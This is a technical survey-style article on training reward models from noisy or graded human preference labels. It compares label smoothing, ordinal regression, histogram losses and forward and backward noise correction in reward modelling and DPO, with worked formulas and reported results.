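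When the researchers replaced some training targets with random values, error rose less with HL-Gauss than with squared error, though more than with absolute error. Farebrother and colleagues added random noise to the rewards in recorded Atari games and also found that HL-Gauss degraded more slowly than squared error. HL-Gauss had no clear advantage in games without random dynamics, which suggests that much of its benefit comes from handling noise.

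None of these experiments used human ratings of text. Histogram losses also sometimes do worse than the ordinary loss. In one of Imani and colleagues' forecasting tests, a linear model's squared error was 0.38 with HL-Gauss and 0.07 with the ordinary loss. They attribute the gains in other tests mainly to easier optimisation, because HL-Gauss keeps the slope of the loss small. That is probably less useful on a five-grade scale, where errors can't exceed four grades.

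### Smoothing toward a neighbouring category

Label smoothing for several classes usually spreads a little of the probability evenly over all of them. On a scale of 1 to 5, spreading 10% this way pulls the mean of the target toward the midpoint of 3, so a rating of 4 becomes 3.9 and a rating of 5 becomes 4.8. In Imani and colleagues' experiments, mixing in a uniform distribution increased the error on all four datasets.

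Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling*, reject uniform smoothing because some mistakes matter more than others. Their reward model predicts how people would distribute a response over six categories, each with a fixed reward:

| | Helpful | Neutral | Not helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Harmful | −1 | −1.5 | −3 |

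If every rater calls a response helpful and harmless, uniform smoothing still assigns some probability to all three harmful categories. Li and colleagues instead lower the target probability for the chosen category from 1 to 0.999 and give the remaining 0.001 to the next most likely category, such as "neutral, harmless".

They prove that moving probability only to the neighbouring category introduces less bias than spreading it over all the others, with bias measured as the probability moved times the change in reward. If smoothing moves 10% of the probability, the expected reward falls from 1 to 0.95 when it all goes to the neighbouring category and to 0.78 when it is spread over the other five. At the 0.1% they use, the expected rewards are 0.9995 and 0.9978, so the choice probably has little effect in their system. Their main experiments compare losses and do not isolate the effect of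 smoothing.

The proof assumes that the next most likely category is also the closest in reward. This is a problem for unhelpful but harmless responses, which have the same reward of −1 as helpful but harmful ones. Choosing the category closest in reward would move probability from harmless to harmful responses, which is the mistake Li and colleagues want to avoid. A developer needs to decide which categories are neighbours by their meaning, because neither a unanimous vote nor the reward table shows which are.

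On an ordered scale, one-sided smoothing also moves the mean of the target. For a rating of 4, moving 10% of the probability to grade 3 lowers the mean to 3.9, while a bell curve that spreads the same 10% equally over grades 3 and 5 leaves it at 4.

### Graded comparisons

Raters can also grade a comparison, for instance by calling one response "slightly better". *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) treats each grade as an estimate of the share of people who prefer response A. "Better" becomes 1, "slightly better" 0.75 and "same" 0.5, with 0.25 and 0 when B is "slightly better" or "better". These numbers go into the same soft-label loss as vote fractions. The framework assumes only that the labels for a pair average out to the true share.

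Under that assumption, finer labels have lower variance. Suppose that 80% of people prefer A. A label of 0 or 1 that is correct on average has a variance of 0.16. If raters can also answer 0.5 and always choose one of the two labels nearest to 0.8, the variance falls to 0.06, and with all five labels to 0.01.

The general proof starts from the fact that randomly rounding a fine label produces a coarse one. Replacing each 0.75 with a 1 three-quarters of the time and a 0 otherwise keeps the average but adds randomness. Because the loss is linear in the label, every reward model's expected loss stays the same. Liu and colleagues show that the Rademacher complexity is no higher with fine labels than with coarse ones. This quantity measures how well a class of models can fit random noise, and it limits how far training and test performance can differ. The result also holds for DPO.

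To test this, they used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to supply the "true" share for each pair and sampled labels from it at different levels of detail. They then trained two small reward models and tested them on RewardBench.

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact share | 81.9% | 87.0% |

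Most of the gain came from adding a third level. On new pairs from the training distribution, results with two-level and exact labels differed by less than one percentage point.

The simulated labels were unbiased by construction, but human labels may not be. If "slightly better" corresponds to 60% of people preferring A, coding it as 0.75 trains the model toward a margin of 1.1 instead of 0.4, and collecting more labels won't correct this. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would agree, but raters may not be good at estimating that.

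Their experiment with ties is relevant to the HelpSteer datasets, which exclude near-ties from training. With the number of pairs fixed, making a quarter of them ties raised accuracy on the training distribution by about one percentage point for both models. RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2% to 84.9% for Gemma and barely changed for Llama. The cross-entropy against the true shares fell much more sharply, from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma, probably because ties stop the model from learning extreme margins. Training only on ties failed because a model can then fit the data perfectly by giving every response the same score.

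Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, avoid assigning a number to each grade. They apply ordinal regression to the difference d between two responses' scores and learn the cut points along with the reward model. For seven grades from −3 to 3, their best version learns three positive cut points and mirrors them on the negative side. With cut points at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, a difference of 2 gives these probabilities:

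| Strongly prefer A | Prefer A | Slightly prefer A | Same | Any preference for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 35% | 20% | 11% | 8% |

The training also penalises large cut points. Without this penalty, a model that orders every pair correctly could keep lowering its loss by multiplying all its scores and cut points by the same number.

Across three language models and two HelpSteer datasets, the symmetric ordinal model averaged 78.5% on RewardBench. Three common ways of using preference strength had lower averages. Requiring a larger margin for stronger preferences averaged 75.4%, weighting those pairs more heavily averaged 76.8%, and assigning fixed soft labels averaged 73.8%. The symmetric ordinal model beat all three in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so it is better on average but not reliably better for a particular model.

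The learned cut points were more useful for predicting how strong a preference was. On 448 test pairs, the ordinal model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. The other reward models, with cut points fitted afterwards, reached at most 16.1% and 48.7%. The paper's introduction gives about 85% within one grade, which does not match this test.

Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the average margin on wrongly ranked RewardBench pairs fell from 3.83 with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to 0.50 with their framework. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalty on the cut points can shrink all the scores, including those on correctly ranked pairs. The number of errors, which doesn't depend on the size of the scores, also fell from 433 to 282. The framework still assumes that all raters share the same cut points, so it cannot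 correct for differences in how they use the scale. A later section covers its performance with deliberately corrupted labels.

### A plain classifier for winners and losers

The methods above aim to preserve the strength of a preference. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that a reward model often needs only *order consistency*, which means ranking responses in the same order as the true reward. If a system generates 500 responses and returns the highest-scoring one, any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leads to the same choice. The Bradley-Terry model also estimates the probability of each preference, which may be harder than the task requires.

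Their alternative splits each pair into two separate examples, the winner labelled 1 and the loser labelled 0, and trains an ordinary binary classifier on them. Its log odds serve as the reward. The classifier estimates how likely a response is to win against a typical opponent, whereas Bradley-Terry estimates its chance against a particular one. If the classifier labels both responses in a pair correctly, it also ranks them correctly, so reducing its errors on single responses limits its errors on pairs.

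This discards the opponent's identity, so a good response that lost to an excellent one gets the same label as a terrible response. These errors average out if opponents are random, but the responses could be ranked in the wrong order if strong ones mostly face other strong ones. Even the correct order is not enough for reinforcement learning that maximises average reward, because stretching part of the reward scale keeps the order but can change which language model has the highest average.

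Sun and colleagues prove that a model that agrees closely enough with the annotations will usually agree with the true order. The proof requires more than 85% agreement with the annotations. Even a perfect model falls short of that when 15% or more of the labels are wrong, so the guarantee doesn't apply at the error rates common in human preference data, where the evidence for the classifier is experimental.

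In the experiments, an existing reward model simulated the annotators and chose the better response with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the true difference in reward and β is the annotator's skill. Raising β from 0.5 to 10 lowered the error rate from 38% to 5%. The researchers trained small reward models on embeddings of responses from six language models, using 40,000 comparisons for each. They then measured the true reward of the response each model ranked best out of 500.

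Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but the classifiers lost less performance as errors increased. The classifiers' advantage is surprising because the simulated annotators followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, up to the scale of the rewards. A wrong assumption about the annotators therefore can't explain it, but how the two methods train on limited data might. The result may not carry over to reward models made by fine-tuning a whole language model, or to human raters whose errors are not random.

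Annotation errors are less likely when comparing responses to different prompts, because these responses usually differ more in quality. In experiments, such comparisons produced better reward models, especially when the responses to any one prompt were similar. Graded ratings provide these pairs without further annotation, since a response rated 4 on one prompt can be paired with a response rated 2 on another, as long as raters apply the scale consistently across prompts.

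### Quality classifiers for pretraining data

Developers use graded targets on a much larger scale when they select web pages for pretraining. A language model grades a sample of pages, a smaller model learns to predict those grades, and developers keep pages that the smaller model scores above a cut-off.

In FineWeb-Edu, a widely copied example described in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Llama 3 70B graded 460,000 pages for educational quality from 0 to 5. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reuses the prompt, which adds points one at a time. A page gets its first point for some basic information on an educational topic, its third for introducing key concepts from school curricula, and its fifth for being outstanding teaching material.

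The FineWeb team then trained a linear regression on embeddings of the pages. With a cut-off at 3, it reached an F1 score of 82% on 50,000 held-out pages. F1 combines precision (the share of kept pages that are suitable) with recall (the share of suitable pages that are kept). Filtering 15 trillion tokens with the regression took 6,000 GPU hours and left 1.3 trillion. A language model trained on this selection needed almost ten times fewer tokens to match the final MMLU score of one trained on another dataset, Matrix. The grades evidently contain useful information, although MMLU consists largely of exam questions and so favours educational text.

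Later projects changed the language, the criteria or the target. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) trained a regression on GPT-4o's grades and reached an F1 of 0.77 with a cut-off at 3. The English classifier scored 0.48 on Portuguese pages, and 0.13 when it had to predict the exact grade. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), three regression models grade German pages for coherence, information value and educational quality, and the strictest selection keeps only pages that pass all three cut-offs. Two of those cut-offs are at the maximum grade, where random grading errors can only lower a score, so the filter probably rejects many pages that should pass.

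*FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) uses unordered classes, which suit its task of sorting individual lines into nine types such as clean text. The classifiers identified clean lines with an F1 of about 0.9, but their unweighted average F1 across all nine classes was only 0.63 to 0.67, so they were much worse at telling some kinds of low-quality line apart. This matters little if the filter only decides whether to keep a line.

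The F1 scores for the English and Portuguese classifiers measure agreement with another model's grades, which can be wrong. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), people who graded pages with the FineWeb-Edu prompt gave scores 0.77 points lower on average than Llama 3.1 70B did. These were the pages whose classifier scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages. Raising the cut-off would easily correct a constant gap, but no cut-off can correct the classifier's bias towards Wikipedia's style. Rewriting pages in that style raised their scores in all 26 subject areas tested.

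## What label smoothing does to a preference model

A comparison has only two possible outcomes, so any probability that label smoothing takes from the recorded winner goes to the loser. With a smoothing weight of α = 0.1, a record that A beat B becomes a 90% chance that A is better and a 10% chance that B is. Every pair gets the same two numbers, whether the choice was easy or hard, so unlike the fraction of annotators who voted for A, they contain no information about the pair.

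### From image classifiers to reward models

Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing in 2016 for Inception, an image classifier. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) reports that it reduced Inception's error rate slightly, from 23.1% to 22.8%. A speech recognition system's word error rate fell further, from 8.9% to 7.0% or less. In machine translation, the original Transformer gained half a point of BLEU, a measure of translation quality, but became worse at predicting the next word.

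These projects used smoothing to reduce overconfidence, not to handle wrong labels. *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2020) found that most work on noisy labels still did not mention smoothing. Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, applied it to noisy preference labels in a 2023 note. Wang, Zheng and colleagues, who trained the ten reward models on HH-RLHF, then used the same loss for reward models.

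The image papers mix the hard label with a uniform distribution over all classes, including the recorded one. With two classes, half of the uniform weight goes to the recorded label, so their smoothing weight of 0.1 corresponds to α = 0.05 here.

### The smoothed loss and its gradient

If m is the margin, the smoothed loss for one pair is

L(m) = −(1 − α) log σ(m) − α log σ(−m).

The first term is the ordinary loss on the recorded label, and the second is the ordinary loss on the reverse label. Because σ(−m) = e^(−m) σ(m), log σ(−m) equals log σ(m) − m. Substituting this gives

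L(m) = −log σ(m) + αm,

which is the Bradley-Terry loss plus α times the margin. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, derive this for generative reward models. These are language models that read both responses at once and answer "A" or "B". Their margin is the difference between the raw scores of the two answers. The algebra is the same for a reward model that scores each response separately.

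The slope of the loss determines how hard one example pushes the margin up:

push = 1 − σ(m) − α.

This is the ordinary weight, one minus the probability the model gives to the recorded choice, with α subtracted. It reaches zero when σ(m) = 1 − α, at a margin of log((1 − α)/α). That margin is 2.94 at α = 0.05, 2.20 at α = 0.1 and 1.39 at α = 0.2. The weight is negative at larger margins, so training on the example brings the two scores closer together.

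| Margin | Probability of recorded choice | Push, α = 0 | Push, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | −0.08 |

Unlike the ordinary loss, the smoothed loss has a minimum. With α = 0.1, the minimum is 0.325, at a margin of 2.20, and the loss rises again at larger margins.

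The term αm pushes the model toward the answer that the rater did not choose, with the same force α at every margin. It does not penalize the size of the margin, since it is negative when the margin is negative. In the necklace example, a dissenting label pushed on the model about seven times as hard as an agreeing one, 0.88 against 0.12. With α = 0.1, these fall to 0.78 and 0.02, so the dissenting label now pushes about forty times as hard. Smoothing therefore mainly stops the model from growing more confident about labels it already predicts, and does little to weaken a wrong label that contradicts its prediction.

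### Why smoothing does not remove noise

The limit of 2.20 applies to a single record. A reward model also learns from similar pairs, some of which have opposite labels. If a share p of those labels favor A, the smoothed loss is lowest when the model's probability is

α + (1 − 2α)p,

as Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, show. The formula multiplies the distance between p and one half by 1 − 2α. Random flips at a noise rate of ε do the same thing with a factor of 1 − 2ε, so smoothing noisy labels shrinks the distance twice.

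Suppose that 90% of people prefer A, the noise rate is 0.2 and α is 0.1:

| | Probability of A | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| True preference | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| After 20% random flips | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| After flips and smoothing | 0.692 | 0.81 |

The preference order stays the same, as it does whenever both ε and α are below one half, but smoothing has moved the model further from the true preference. On average, the result is the same as training without smoothing on data in which 26% of labels are flipped. Lukasik and colleagues likewise point out that smoothing image labels is equivalent to adding symmetric noise. Unlike real flips, though, smoothing adds no randomness to the labels, because it uses the average result of the flips.

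Label smoothing counts label errors twice when a model can learn from many similar pairs. If everyone prefers A and 20% of labels are flipped, 80% of the labels favor A, so the data already reflect the error rate. Smoothing with α = 0.2 lowers the model's target further, to 0.68. The usual intuition for smoothing, that the model should be only 80% sure of each label if 20% are wrong, is reasonable for a single label when nothing is known about the responses. Undoing the noise requires moving probabilities away from one half, which the loss corrections in the next section do by subtracting the loss on the reverse label instead of adding it.

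### What smoothing saves in variance

Smoothing can still reduce the total error when labels are scarce. Huang and colleagues treat choosing α as a trade-off between bias and variance. Each label gives an estimate of the gradient that the true preference probability would produce. At α = 0, this estimate is correct on average but depends heavily on which label the rater happened to give. At α = ½, both labels lead to the same target, so the variance is zero, but the model learns nothing.

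If p is now the true probability that people prefer A, the target for one label has an expected squared error of

α²(1 − 2p)² + (1 − 2α)²p(1 − p).

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Their sum is lowest at α = 2p(1 − p), which agrees with the formula Huang and colleagues derive for the gradient. When 90% of people prefer A, the best α is 0.18, which lowers the error from 0.090 to 0.058. The best α is ½ for an even split and zero for a unanimous preference.

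These values are for a single label. If the model pools ten labels from pairs it treats alike, the variance falls to a tenth and the bias stays the same, so the best α for a 90% preference drops from 0.18 to about 0.03. Smoothing should therefore matter most for a large model trained on few comparisons, and a weight that suits a small dataset may be too high for a large one.

Shrinking a vote fraction with k imaginary votes and n real ones is the same as smoothing with α = k/(2(n + k)). For a pair with one vote, α = 0.1 is the same as adding a quarter of an imaginary vote. A fixed α smooths one vote and fifty unanimous votes equally, whereas shrinkage with a fixed k smooths the fifty votes less.

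### Margins that no longer add up

If smoothing or noise shrank every margin by the same factor, a developer could multiply the scores to restore them. But the shrinkage is uniform only for distances from one half, and converting the probabilities back into margins makes it uneven. As Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, point out, the log odds of a noisy preference differ from those of the clean one. With a shrinkage factor of 0.8, from either 10% flips or α = 0.1, the margins change as follows:

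| True margin | Shrunken margin | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 79% |
| 1 | 0.78 | 78% |
| 2 | 1.42 | 71% |
| 4 | 2.05 | 51% |
| 8 | 2.19 | 27% |

Small margins lose about a fifth of their size, while large ones all end up close to 2.20.

Suppose three responses have true scores of 4, 2 and 0. After shrinkage, the first should beat the second by 1.42 and the second should beat the third by 1.42, which puts the first 2.83 ahead of the third. But the margin between the first and third, when they are compared directly, shrinks from 4 to 2.05, so no single set of scores can fit all three comparisons.

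A reward model cannot match all three smoothed labels at once. If the data contain all three comparisons equally often, the loss is lowest when the rewards of neighboring responses are about 1.21 apart and those of the first and third are 2.43 apart. The model then gives the first response a 77% chance of beating the second, where the smoothed label is 80%, and a 92% chance of beating the third, where the label is 89%. If the data contain only the two comparisons between neighbors, the rewards of the first and third end up 2.83 apart. The reward gap between two responses therefore depends partly on which other comparisons the developer collected.

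These distortions can change which language model has the highest average reward, even when they preserve the order of responses. For example, raters might compare every response with one reference response that has a score of 0. One language model always gives a response with a true score of 2. Another gives a response with a true score of 4 in 60% of cases and the reference response otherwise, so its true average is 2.4. After shrinkage, the first model averages 1.42 and the second 1.23, so training would favor the worse model.

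A generative reward model avoids the compromise because it judges each pair directly and doesn't need one consistent scale. It can fit margins of 1.42, 1.42 and 2.05 exactly. But reinforcement learning still needs a reward for a single response. In GRAM, that reward is the model's probability that the response beats a reference response, averaged over both orders of presentation. If the model matches smoothed targets with α = 0.1, the rewards fall between 0.1 and 0.9 instead of between 0 and 1. The shrinkage is uniform, so a developer could undo it by rescaling the rewards.

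### Conservative DPO

*Conservative DPO* is DPO with the smoothed loss. Chowdhury and colleagues credit it to Mitchell's note. In DPO, a response's score is β times the logarithm of how much more likely the language model has become to write it than a fixed reference model, usually the model before training. The margin is

m = β [log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l))],

where w is the recorded winner, l is the loser, π is the probability under the model in training and π_ref is the probability under the reference model. A higher β is meant to keep the model closer to the reference.

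With the ordinary loss and a single hard label, the best margin is infinite whatever the value of β, so β doesn't limit how far the model can move. Smoothing does, because the loss starts to rise once the expression in brackets exceeds log((1 − α)/α)/β, which is about 22 for α = 0.1 and β = 0.1. At that point, the winner's odds relative to the loser have grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Spread evenly over two responses of 200 tokens each, this requires changing the probability of each token by only about 5%, so training could plausibly reach the limit.

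Chowdhury and colleagues derive the loss from a model of the noise. If labels flip with probability ε, a recorded preference should have probability (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m), and the exact loss is the negative logarithm of this sum. Taking the logarithms of σ(m) and σ(−m) before averaging gives the smoothed loss with α = ε. By Jensen's inequality, the smoothed loss is never lower than the exact loss, so conservative DPO minimises an upper bound. The two losses differ most when the model is confident. With ε = 0.1 and a margin of 4, the exact loss is 0.12 and still falling as the margin grows, while the smoothed loss is 0.42 and rising. The exact loss is a form of forward correction, one of the methods that undo noise.

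Compared with ordinary DPO, label smoothing lowers the weight of each example's update by α but leaves its direction unchanged until the margin reaches its limit. Correct and flipped labels lose the same amount of weight because the loss doesn't distinguish between them.

The "label_smoothing" setting in TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models with preference data, can cause confusion because it has served opposite purposes. An older version of the *TRL documentation* says that a value between 0 and 0.5 turns on conservative DPO. The more recent *DPO Trainer* page describes the setting only for two other losses, EXO and Robust DPO. In Robust DPO, the value is an assumed rate of flipped labels that the loss is designed to correct for, so a higher value moves the model's probabilities away from one half. A developer who copies "label_smoothing = 0.1" from an old recipe into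 Robust DPO would get the reverse of smoothing. The default is zero in both versions.

### The first explanation for its benefits: a limit on confidence

Since smoothing adds to the bias from noise, any benefit must come from how models learn from limited data. Smoothing may help by stopping them from becoming too sure of individual labels. A large network can memorise its training set, including the mislabeled pairs. With α = 0.1, memorising a mislabeled pair pushes its margin to 2.20 at most.

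Müller and colleagues measured how label smoothing affects expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, in image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 categories, smoothing reduced this error from 0.150 to 0.024. But dividing the outputs of a model trained without smoothing by a constant after training reduced it to 0.021. Better calibration alone is therefore a weak reason to smooth, because a developer can get it more simply.

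Those labels had no added noise. When Lukasik and colleagues replaced 20% of CIFAR-100 labels at random, moving about 10% of the probability to other classes barely changed the calibration error, from 0.111 to 0.108, and moving about 20% raised it to 0.156. Smoothing made the model less confident in both correct and wrong labels. Still, with 20% smoothing, the model predicted the wrong label it was trained on for 8% of the mislabeled training images, down from 18%. This supports the idea that smoothing discourages memorisation, at least in image classifiers.

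Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained a reward model on the 10% of preference pairs in HH-RLHF with the largest average margins. With hard labels, the training loss quickly fell to almost zero while the loss on new pairs rose. Soft labels kept the training loss from approaching zero, and the model did better on new pairs. They think the hard labels led the model to learn superficial patterns. The pairs in this subset were the least likely to be mislabeled, so the benefit of soft labels probably came from limiting overconfidence rather than from handling wrong labels.

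Limiting confidence can also destroy useful information. Müller and colleagues found that smoothing pulled images of the same class into tight clusters, erasing differences in how closely each image resembled other classes. A smoothed network could be more accurate than an ordinary one but still be a worse teacher for a second network trained on its outputs. In one test on handwritten digits, the smoothed teacher had an error rate of 0.59%, compared with 0.67% for a teacher trained with dropout, another method of limiting overfitting. But the smoothed teacher's student had an error rate of 0.91%, compared with 0.74% for the dropout teacher's student.

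A reward model is also a teacher, since a language model is trained on its scores. When each pair has only one vote, smoothing gives slight and overwhelming preferences the same target margin of 2.20. If the reward model is flexible enough to match every target, its margins will not show how strong each preference was. Hard labels don't record this strength either, but a model trained on them for a limited time often reaches larger margins on easier pairs. Müller and colleagues did not study preference models, so it is uncertain how much of this difference smoothing erases in practice.

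### The second explanation: smaller weights

The smoothed loss can also be split in a way that separates the label from the penalty:

L(m) = (1 − 2α)[−log σ(m)] + α[−log σ(m) − log σ(−m)].

The second bracket has the same value whichever response won, and it is smallest when the margin is zero. It therefore acts as a regulariser, a penalty that favours simpler models regardless of the labels. Lukasik and colleagues prove that setting all of a linear classifier's weights to zero minimises this penalty, so smoothing pulls the weights toward zero, as the common L2 penalty on squared weights does.

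To illustrate how this could help, they use two clusters of points, one positive and one negative. Mislabeling 5% of the negative points as positive moved the classifier's boundary toward the negative cluster. Increasing the smoothing gradually returned the boundary to its correct position, and an L2 penalty had a similar effect.

This example applies more directly to quality classifiers than to reward models. Such one-sided errors can shift the boundary of a classifier that judges single texts. A linear reward model compares the features of two responses, and swapping the responses must reverse the result, so its boundary is fixed at a difference of zero. Noise can still change the relative weights of the features, for example if raters often miss invented facts in long answers, but the two-cluster experiment did not test this.

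Shrinking all the weights equally would not correct such an error, because the ranking of responses would stay the same. Smoothing shrinks weights this way in a linear model trained with squared error on centered data, where it multiplies every weight by 1 − 2α. It has nearly the same effect with the logistic loss when margins are small, because the penalty is then roughly proportional to the squared margin. An L2 penalty instead shrinks the weights most for features that vary little in the data, where the estimates are least reliable. When margins are large, smoothing can change the ranking by limiting the influence of a few confident examples that would otherwise dominate the fit. Lukasik and colleagues say that the exact relationship between smoothing and weight shrinkage remains open, and their results for linear models may not explain what happens in deep networks.

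## Correcting the training loss for a known error rate

Random label flips make a reward model too unsure of every preference, and label smoothing makes it even less sure. A developer who knows the noise rate ε can correct for the flips by changing the loss. *Forward correction* uses ε to convert the model's prediction for the clean label into a prediction for the noisy label, then compares that with the noisy label. *Backward correction* reweights the loss so that its average over the random flips equals the loss on clean labels. The names come from *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016), which multiplies a network's predictions by a matrix of flip probabilities in the forward method and its losses by the inverse of that matrix in the backward method.

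### Forward correction

Forward correction uses the exact loss that conservative DPO approximates. It is the negative logarithm of a noisy record's probability, with one term for labels that survived and one for labels that flipped:

F(m) = −log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)].

Suppose again that 90% of people prefer A and ε is 0.2, so that 74% of the labels favor A. The corrected loss is lowest when 0.8σ + 0.2(1 − σ) = 0.74, which gives σ = 0.9, the true share. Without the correction, the loss would be lowest at σ = 0.74.

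Forward correction was part of RLHF early on, though not under that name. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained a reward model on contractors' comparisons of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. It assumed a 10% chance that a person answers uniformly at random. Half of those random answers pick the preferred clip, so the probability of a recorded preference with margin m is 0.9σ(m) + 0.05, which is forward correction with ε = 0.05. The paper's reason for the adjustment is that people have a constant chance of making an error, however different the clips are. Under the plain Bradley-Terry model, the chance of an error approaches zero as the margin grows. At a margin of 10 it is about 1 in 22,000, compared with 1 in 20 under the adjusted model.

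### Backward correction

Write L(m) = −log σ(m) for the ordinary loss on a record, and L(−m) for the loss on the same record reversed. The backward-corrected loss is

B(m) = [(1 − ε)L(m) − εL(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

To see that it is unbiased, take a pair whose correct label has margin m. The dataset holds that label with probability 1 − ε and its reverse with probability ε. In the average, the terms in L(−m) cancel:

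(1 − ε)B(m) + εB(−m) = [(1 − ε)² − ε²]L(m) / (1 − 2ε) = L(m).

With a margin of 2, the clean loss is 0.13. At an error rate of ε = 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.54 on a correct record and 2.79 on a flipped one, so its average is 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79 ≈ 0.13, the same as the clean loss.

Chowdhury and colleagues call the DPO version of this loss robust DPO. They derived it by seeking a quantity whose log odds are the same with and without noise. The ratio σ(m)^(1−ε) / σ(−m)^ε has this property, because dividing it by its counterpart for the reversed pair and taking the logarithm gives m. The ratio's negative logarithm, divided by 1 − 2ε, is B(m). The proof above doesn't depend on the form of L, so the same correction works for reward models and for versions of DPO with a squared or hinge loss.

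The forward-corrected loss, like the clean loss, is lowest at the true preference probability, so both favor the same model. Forward correction has been criticized because its average differs from the clean loss, but this affects only the loss's value. With enough data and a flexible enough model, forward and backward correction recover the same preferences.

They reach that result differently, as the slope of each loss shows. The table gives the push that one record exerts on the margin under each loss, with ε and α both set to 0.2.

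| Margin | Ordinary loss | Smoothing | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 0.05 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

At a margin of 2, a label that contradicts the model's preference has a gradient about seven times as large as one that agrees with it. Both corrections reduce this ratio to 2.7. At larger margins, the corrected ratio never exceeds 4, which is the ratio of correct labels to flipped ones.

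Backward correction does this by adding ε/(1 − 2ε), here one third, to every push. As Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge, flipped labels therefore push harder in the wrong direction than in ordinary DPO. The method relies on correct labels outnumbering them. Forward correction instead shrinks the push toward zero when the model strongly agrees or strongly disagrees with a label. This protects a good model from flipped labels, but a model that starts out confidently wrong learns almost nothing from correct ones.

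*Best Transition Matrix Esitimation or Best Label Noise Robustness Classifier?* (2025) gives another reason to prefer forward correction: it avoids inverting the noise matrix, which can be numerically unstable. For preference pairs, the inversion amounts to dividing by 1 − 2ε, which already means multiplying by ten at ε = 0.45.

### Smoothing with a negative weight

Since L(−m) = L(m) + m, the backward loss simplifies to

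B(m) = L(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε).

The smoothed loss was L(m) + αm, so backward correction is label smoothing with α = −ε/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.2, α is −0.33 and the target (1 − α, α) becomes (1.33, −0.33). Neither number is a valid probability, but a response's average target over many labels usually is. If 74% of the labels are for A, the average target for A is 0.74 × 1.33 − 0.26 × 0.33, or about 0.90.

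Wei, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *To Smooth or Not?*, turned this into a general rule for symmetric noise. Let α* be the smoothing weight that works best on clean labels. Flips and smoothing together should shrink probabilities as much as α* does on clean labels, so (1 − 2ε)(1 − 2α) must equal 1 − 2α*. This gives

α = (α* − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

If the noise rate is below α*, the rule gives a positive smoothing weight α, though a smaller one than on clean data. If the noise rate equals α*, the noise already provides all the smoothing needed, so α should be zero. At higher noise rates, α is negative. With α* = 0.1, for example, α is 0.06 at a noise rate of 5%, −0.17 at 20% and −1.5 at 40%. With α* = 0, the rule is the same as backward correction.

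The rule concerns averages over the noisy labels and treats α* as fixed. This is a limitation because one reason to smooth clean labels is that there are too few of them, and each noisy label carries even less information. Wei and colleagues also describe forward correction as a form of negative smoothing. The two have the same minimum when data are plentiful, but they are different losses, as the table of pushes shows.

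### What the correction costs

Removing the bias increases the variance. For a pair whose correct label has margin m, the corrected loss has variance

ε(1 − ε)m² / (1 − 2ε)².

The factor in front of m² is 0.14 at ε = 0.1, 0.44 at 0.2 and 6 at 0.4. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that dropping the division by 1 − 2ε keeps the variance bounded without changing which model is best. But it also shrinks the average loss, so the signal-to-noise ratio doesn't improve.

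Their guarantee for robust DPO has the same dependence on ε. If the model has d parameters and trains on n pairs, its expected reward falls short of the best possible by an amount of order

√(d/n) / (1 − 2ε).

To keep the shortfall constant, n must grow as 1/(1 − 2ε)². The proof assumes that the developer knows ε, that the model's scores are linear in fixed features with bounded weights, and that the responses in the data cover all of those features well. For neural networks in general, the bound on the error in the learned parameters doesn't shrink to zero as data accumulate, so the guarantee is best read as a guide to how n must grow with ε.

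Matching the precision of clean labels can take more than 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many noisy ones. In the simpler task of estimating the share p of people who prefer A from labels on similar pairs, the factor is 1 + ε(1 − ε)/[(1 − 2ε)²p(1 − p)]. This equals 1/(1 − 2ε)² for an even split, but it is much larger when nearly everyone prefers the same option, because clean labels would hardly vary and the flips cause most of the variance.

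| Noise rate | Data needed, 50% prefer A | Data needed, 90% prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 0.2 | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
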